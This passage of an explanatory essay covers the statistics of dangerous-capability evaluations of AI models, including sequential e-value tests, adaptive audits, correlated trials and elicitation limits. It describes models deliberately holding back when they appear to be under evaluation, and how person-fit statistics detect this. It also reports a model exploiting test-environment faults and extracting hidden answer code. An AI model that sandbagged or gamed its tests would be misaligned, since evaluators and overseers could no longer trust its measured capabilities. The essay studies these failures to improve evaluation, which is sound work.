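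The likelihood ratio Λ, which starts at 1, is an example. For a model at the threshold, the average factor per trial is 0.90 × 1.089 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 1, so Λ stays at 1 on average. For a model above the threshold, the average factor is below 1. Λ is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true.

If the null hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality limits the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α to at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. The average final amount is at most $1, and anyone who quits has at least $20, so at most one gambler in twenty can reach $20. Evaluators can therefore check after every trial, stop at any time, and clear the model whenever the evidence reaches 20. The false-clearance rate stays at or below 5% even if they continue indefinitely, which the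 p-value could not guarantee.

The alternative that evaluators bet on affects only how fast evidence accumulates. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-valuator* that the likelihood ratio for the true alternative has the fastest average growth on a logarithmic scale. A wrong alternative can be much slower. If the true rate is 0.05, evidence based on a rate of 0.02 takes roughly 7,000 trials on average to reach 20, whereas evidence based on 0.05 takes roughly 180. Evaluators who don't know the true rate can re-estimate it before each trial, and the guarantee still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

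Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, build a drug-approval procedure on this principle. After each batch of patients, the company decides whether to pay for another, and the regulator approves the drug once the product of the batches' evidence reaches 1/κ. The probability of approving a drug that falls short of the standard is then at most κ, whatever the company's strategy. For a batch of n patients with X recoveries and a required recovery rate θ_b, the evidence is

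E = exp(X − n × ln(1 + θ_b(e − 1)))

In a clearance test, a failed trial takes the place of a recovery, and the required rate is 0.90. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 1.067 and each success multiplies it by 0.393, as in a likelihood ratio whose alternative is a success rate of 0.039. With this alternative, the evidence reaches 20 after 46 trials with no successes, compared with 36 trials when the alternative is 0.02. However, testing a model with a true success rate of 0.05 takes about 200 trials on average, instead of 7,000 with the 0.02 alternative.

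This arrangement would suit a regulator who leaves testing to developers. A developer gains nothing by choosing a convenient moment to stop, and it has a reason to continue if its model is harmless. It could still cheat by discarding poor results and starting again, since two separate attempts give a model at the threshold almost a 10% chance of clearance. To prevent this, the regulator would have to see every trial and count the earlier results after any restart.

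Sadhuka and colleagues use e-processes within a single attempt to stop an AI agent that is heading for a wrong answer. On one dataset, this kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the usual text. In a capability test, however, stopping attempts early can make it more likely that a model is falsely cleared. If it wrongly ended 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded, a model at the threshold would have a measured success rate of 0.095, and the 50-trial test would falsely clear it 4.2% of the time instead of 3.4%.

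### When the evaluator is still searching

The tests so far use tasks that someone chose in advance. In practice, evaluators often look for a weak spot, follow up on whatever seems promising, and change their approach as they learn. Zhou and colleagues ask what such a search can prove. Their subject is poor performance. A failure mode is a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a stated standard. They set up two null hypotheses:

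- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the system has one.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m observations and stay on it from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

An auditor can test the first hypothesis from the start, with evidence that grows whenever the system does badly on the inputs the auditor picks. The auditor may waste early observations while learning where to look. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the initial stake among many bets, each starting at a different observation, so that a bet placed after the learning period can still win.

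The second hypothesis is harder to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that no test that remains valid at every stopping time can have more power than its size before the budget is spent, so it does no better than rejecting at random. The proof compares two auditors. The first never settles on a failure mode, while the second makes the same choices up to observation m − 1 and then settles on one for good. The null hypothesis is false for the first auditor and true for the second, but their data have the same distribution until observation m, so until then any test must reject equally often for both. From observation m onwards, the auditor can use an ordinary e-process.

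The auditor must be good enough for a passed audit to show that the system has no failure modes. If the auditor's strategy is certain to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows. With a weaker auditor, both can be false, because the system may have a failure mode that the auditor won't find.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answered science questions well except in chemistry. They set a standard of 85% and a limit of 250 observations. An auditor who knew about the weakness needed only 15 to 25 observations to prove it. Auditors who sampled evenly across subjects, or followed a plan learned beforehand, frequently passed the flawed systems. An adaptive auditor found the failure more often than either. When there was no failure to find, the better auditors needed substantially more observations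 to pass the system.

A second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, above the standard of 83%, but fell below that standard in 11 of 28 categories. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being given a list of them.

### Carrying the result over to dangerous tasks

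Zhou and colleagues did not study dangerous capabilities, so this is an interpretation. A failure mode would be a group of tasks on which the model's success rate is above the threshold. Rejecting the model's null hypothesis would raise an alarm, and rejecting the auditor's would mean that a team of evaluators had searched for such tasks and found none.

On this reading, the evaluators may raise an alarm as soon as the evidence allows. If they already suspect the right kind of task, and the model succeeds on it 30% of the time against a threshold of 10%, they need a little over 20 trials on average. But they can't end the search early just because the first few weeks produced nothing. This is consistent with the clearance after 35 clean trials, which applies only to one set of tasks under one fixed procedure and doesn't cover tasks the evaluators have yet to think of. A regulator could therefore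 require developers to state the size of the search in advance and to treat any search that falls short of that size as inconclusive.

The method does not transfer perfectly to dangerous capabilities, because Zhou and colleagues count only groups that make up a minimum share of inputs, 5% in their experiments. That makes sense for a hospital, where a weakness matters in proportion to the patients it affects. But an attacker can pick the one kind of task the model is good at, however rare it is in the field, so the minimum share would have to be much smaller and the search much longer. The finding about weak auditors applies more directly, since a team that is poor at eliciting capabilities can spend its whole budget and still pass a model that is over the threshold.

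## What the power calculation takes for granted

The 50-trial clearance test has a false-clearance rate of 3.4% if the trials are independent, the procedure brings out what the model can do, and the graders score every attempt correctly. If these conditions don't hold, the true rate can be many times higher, though the binomial formula still gives 3.4%. Even when they do hold, the result applies only to tasks like those in the test.

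### Trials that resemble one another

Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, or phrase the same request in several ways. A model that fails one of these prompts will probably fail the others, so each further failure adds less information than a failure on a new kind of prompt. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Leslie Kish:

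design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in a group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. If ρ = 1, every trial in a group has the same result. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In an example from Kaur, m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, so the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and a benchmark of 520 prompts has an effective sample size of about 153.

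A model with a harm rate of 1% has a 0.5% chance of producing no harmful output on 520 independent prompts, and a 21% chance on 153. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own success rate, drawn at random around the overall one. The beta-binomial model gives a chance of about 8% here, which is well below 21% but still about 14 times the figure for 520 independent prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same model to simulate benchmarks with several questions per task, and finds that ordinary large-sample confidence intervals fail on them.

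The effect of grouping varies a lot between benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without a correction for it. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

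Estimating ρ also takes data. *GYROval* reports that standard corrections need about 50 groups, and that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at a nominal 5% level have an actual false-positive rate of 8% to 12%. A capability evaluation with ten long tasks falls well short of 50 groups, so its designers would do better to assume a cautious value of ρ from similar evaluations than to trust their own estimate.

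### Why repeated attempts do not replace new tasks

Writing a new task can take weeks, while rerunning an old one takes only computing time, so evaluators are tempted to get their 50 trials by running ten tasks five times each. This is fine if the threshold concerns only those ten tasks, but if it concerns the wider population of similar tasks, the attempts at each task form a cluster and are not independent.

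*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured intraclass correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 for agents that answered the questions in GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning, up to 64 times each. With ten tasks, five attempts per task and a beta-binomial model, correlations in this range have the following effect on the rule that clears a model with 0 or 1 successes:

| Intraclass correlation ρ | Cleared at p = 0.10 (threshold) | Cleared at p = 0.02 |
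|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 74% |
| 0.30 | 12% | 74% |
| 0.50 | 19% | 76% |
| 0.77 | 28% | 79% |

The test still clears most harmless models, but it also clears far too many models at the threshold. To get back to the 5% level when ρ = 0.30, evaluators have to clear only models that fail every attempt, which lowers the power at p = 0.02 to 54%. When ρ = 0.50, a model at the threshold has a 9% chance of failing all 50 attempts, so no result on these ten tasks could clear a model at the 5% level.

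Repeated attempts at the same tasks add evidence very slowly. With ρ = 0.50, evaluators can clear a model that fails one attempt at each of 29 different tasks. With five attempts per task, they need 13 tasks, or 65 attempts in total, and with only four tasks, they need about 1,000 attempts at each. This is because a model at the threshold can do some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly at all. If evaluators happen to choose only tasks it can hardly do, they will see failures however often they repeat them.

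The variance of the average score has the same structure. If σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts at one task, then with n tasks and T attempts at each,

variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

For a fixed total of nT attempts, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as n grows, so it is best to use as many different tasks as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example with 400 attempts in which σ_b² is five times σ_w². The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks and 4 attempts at each than with 10 tasks and 40 at each. Repeating tasks is more worthwhile when results on the same task vary a lot. This was the case for an older agent that got only 6.6% of GAIA's hardest questions right and had the lowest correlation, 0.30.

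Evaluators can't tell from an average score how many times it is worth repeating each question. Keller and colleagues found two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one set, which asks about small tables of data, the models were more consistent across repeats of the same question than on the other set, but their scores varied more from question to question. It is therefore worth repeating each table question fewer times than each question in the other set.

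### What counts as one trial

Kaur shows how the unit of counting can change a published result. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If the unit is the prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic does report that for one of the four prompts, the problem appeared in about half the responses.

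Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment, since users receive responses. For a capability threshold, the rate per prompt may be more relevant, because an attacker can send the same prompt until it works. If a developer publishes both counts, readers can choose which rate to use.

An expert who probes a model with a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. An independent repetition requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Counting every message as a trial overstates the sample size a hundredfold.

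### What the procedure would have brought out

A success rate depends on the testing procedure as well as on the model. Kaur makes this explicit with two rates. In a capability test, q₁ is the probability that the procedure produces a success if the model is capable, and q₀ is the probability that it does so if the model is not. After n independent trials without a success, the odds that the model is capable are multiplied by

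Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a trial is a whole campaign by an expert team, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. One campaign without a success gives Λ₀ = 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds by nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to get the same evidence from a benchmark on which the riskier model has a harm rate of 0.1% and the safer one 0.05%.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, one failed campaign gives Λ₀ = 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Even five failed campaigns together cut the odds less than the single campaign above. The procedure succeeds with capable models as often as before, but it also succeeds with most models that lack the capability, so a failure is only slightly more likely for those models. In a capability test, q₀ can be this high if the instructions contain too many hints or the graders are lenient. Published attack success rates usually measure only q₁, and readers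 can't calculate Λ₀ without q₀.

Evaluators may also overestimate q₁. If they believe it is 0.9 but their poor tools make it 0.3, then with q₀ = 0.1, five failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of 3.5, while the evaluators think the factor is about 59,000. They could not detect the mistake from the failures alone, since an incapable model would fail too.

Evaluators can measure q₁, the probability that the procedure produces a success with a capable model, by running a positive control on a reference model already known to be capable. If the procedure often fails with that model, a failure with the new one is weak evidence that the new one is incapable. A few control runs are not enough. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a q₁ as low as 0.55 at 95% confidence, and in that case one failed campaign only halves the odds that the new model is capable. Showing that q₁ is at least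 0.90 takes 29 successes in a row, just as showing that a success rate is below 0.10 takes 29 failures in a row. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often the procedure succeeds with them.

When a threshold lies above every existing model, no reference model has the capability. A developer could instead train a model on the solutions to the test tasks and use that as the reference. This would show that the tools and grading work, but a model that has learned the answers may need much less help than one that has to work them out. To estimate q₀, evaluators can run the procedure on weaker models that clearly lack the capability. Kaur accepts that q₀ is the harder of the two to estimate and suggests using an upper limit for it, which is cautious because it understates the evidence.

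### Models that hold back

A model may also underperform in a test because its instructions or training lead it to hold back when it appears to be under evaluation. In the first section's example, refusals cut a model's success rate from 20% to 4%, and the 50-trial test cleared it 40% of the time. The 179-trial test, which allows 11 successes and has much higher calculated power, would clear it 94% of the time. More trials give a more precise estimate of the 4%, but the test is meant to measure the 20% the model can achieve when it doesn't refuse.

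A positive control doesn't detect holding back if the reference model does its best and the new model doesn't. If a capable model has a 20% chance of holding back throughout the evaluation, it fails every trial with probability at least 0.20, however many trials are run. An incapable model fails every trial with probability at most 1, so Λ₀ cannot fall below 0.20. In the earlier example, where a wrongful release did 50 times as much harm as a needless delay and the prior chance of danger was one in five, release required a ratio of at most 0.08, so no number of clean trials could justify it.

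Evaluators can look for signs that a model is holding back in its pattern of results. Person-fit statistics, which psychometricians use to find cheating and careless answers, compare a test-taker's results with those expected at its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones fits poorly, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 questions from HarmBench. They told models that an evaluation was under way and to be as cautious as possible, either on every question, only in the category where the model was weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared. They flagged any run that fit worse than 90% of ordinary models, so the false-positive rate was 10%.

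This check caught 80% to 100% of the selective cases, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction. It caught only 35% of the cases in which the model changed its behaviour on every question, because such a model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing a new ability estimate with an older one for the same model caught 84% of these cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind. However, a developer testing a new model can't make this comparison because there is no older estimate.

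These rates come from only 10 or 11 runs for each combination of wording and scope. The lowest result for selective cases, eight detections in ten runs, is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. If one model in twenty held back selectively, about two thirds of the models that the statistic flagged would be false positives. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that they studied models following an instruction, which may be easier to detect than models that learned in training to vary their answers. And because HarmBench scores refusals favorably, the models that held back looked safer than usual, not less capable.

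Person-fit would also be difficult to apply to capability tests because the statistic needs a mix of easy and hard tasks, while a test with high power at the threshold uses tasks of similar difficulty. If all the tasks have the same response curve, every pattern with the same number of successes is equally likely, so the statistic can't flag any of them as unusual. Evaluators who want to use this check should keep some easy tasks, even though these add little power.

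### How scoring changes the result

When successes are rare, even small grading errors can greatly increase the test's error rates. If graders overlook one success in five, a model at the threshold of p = 0.10 has a measured rate of 0.08, and the 50-trial test falsely clears it 8.3% of the time instead of 3.4%. If they wrongly pass one failure in fifty, a harmless model with p = 0.02 has a measured rate of almost 0.04, and its chance of being cleared falls from 74% to 41%.

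A harder problem arises when a model gets the right result in a way the task doesn't allow. METR (2026) ran into this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depends heavily on what METR does with these attempts:

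| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At the 131-day doubling time METR had estimated for progress since 2023, this gap equals about 20 months of progress. The interval under the standard rule excludes both of the other estimates because it doesn't account for uncertainty about which rule to use.

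None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting a failure may understate its ability. Counting a success credits it with skills it never showed, and discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below High, the lower threshold.

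When a test has to end in a verdict, evaluators can base their treatment of cheating on the null hypothesis. In a clearance test, cheating should count as success, because a model that passes under that rule would also pass under the other treatments. In an alarm test, it should count as failure. Suppose a model in the 50-trial test succeeds once honestly and three times by cheating. It passes if evaluators count the three as failures, and also if they discard them, since one success in 47 trials still meets the 5% level. It fails if they count all four as successes. A developer who chooses the treatment after seeing these results can therefore decide whether the model passes.

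### Tasks that stand in for the threat

Evaluators who avoid all these problems have still measured only the success rate on their own tasks. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out, a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test should do about as well on other questions from the same source, but attackers' tasks don't come from that source. A low average success rate can also hide a kind of task the model is good at, and attackers can concentrate on that kind.

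Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test tasks to real ones, a clean run puts no limit on the rate of harm in use. To see how much test and real tasks can differ, Kaur compared the wording of prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of the queries come from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attackers' requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

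Better sampling can't determine what the tasks should be. Duvenaud (2024) describes this problem in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, drawing on his work on evaluations at Anthropic. Tasks such as misleading people about facts can be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up, since a novice who trusts the model is easy to mislead and an expert is not. His team often couldn't say how much expertise a real attack would have to overcome, or which part of the attack would be hard. It's also easy to invent a task that would be frightening if a model passed, such as guessing someone's password by looking at them, but a model that fails may still be dangerous.

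### Can an evaluation put an upper limit on capability?

Barnett and Thiergart, the researchers who made the point about cybersecurity questions, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Their argument has four premises:

- An evaluation records how a model performed under particular prompts, tools and training.
- Other methods can turn failures into successes. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory faults in software. With tools from a later project, Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.
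- Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a procedure brings out the most that a model can do.
- A model can learn from the material it receives while working, so it might acquire the skills it lacked in the test.

They conclude that when an evaluation fails to find a capability, this is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

The Naptime result is good evidence that early tools can miss most of what a model can do, although one large improvement doesn't show how common such improvements are. The most important premise seems to be that evaluators have no principled way to recognise the best procedure. If they had one, they could keep improving their tools until they reached the limit. Positive controls help, but they only show that the procedure works on the reference model. Evaluators can partly test whether models can pick up missing skills as they work, by supplying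 textbooks and worked examples and seeing whether the results improve.

The success rate p in a clearance test refers to a stated testing procedure, so the test isn't meant to set an upper bound on what a model could do under every possible method. If the premises hold, no evaluation can do that. But 50 trials can support, at the 5% level, the claim that "with these tools and this much expert help, the model succeeds on fewer than 10% of such tasks." This claim is useful if the people who might misuse the model can't get much better results from it than the evaluators can.

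Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They write that evaluators only need to consider capabilities that people can bring out when assessing misuse. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, but that current evaluations fall short and evaluators are unlikely to match a state's resources. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

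A conditional bound can also go out of date. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that a model might use other models released after its evaluation as tools. Developers can allow for such improvements with a margin, but a large margin requires many more trials. If new tools could multiply the success rate by 14, as Naptime's did, then keeping attackers' success rate below 10% means showing a rate below 0.7% in the laboratory. That takes 424 trials without a success instead of 29. The assumption that tools multiply the success rate is itself a guess, since a new tool may also remove an obstacle that had kept the rate at zero.

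The reply is weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model could use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out. If it did, a bound based on the evaluators' procedure would give little protection.
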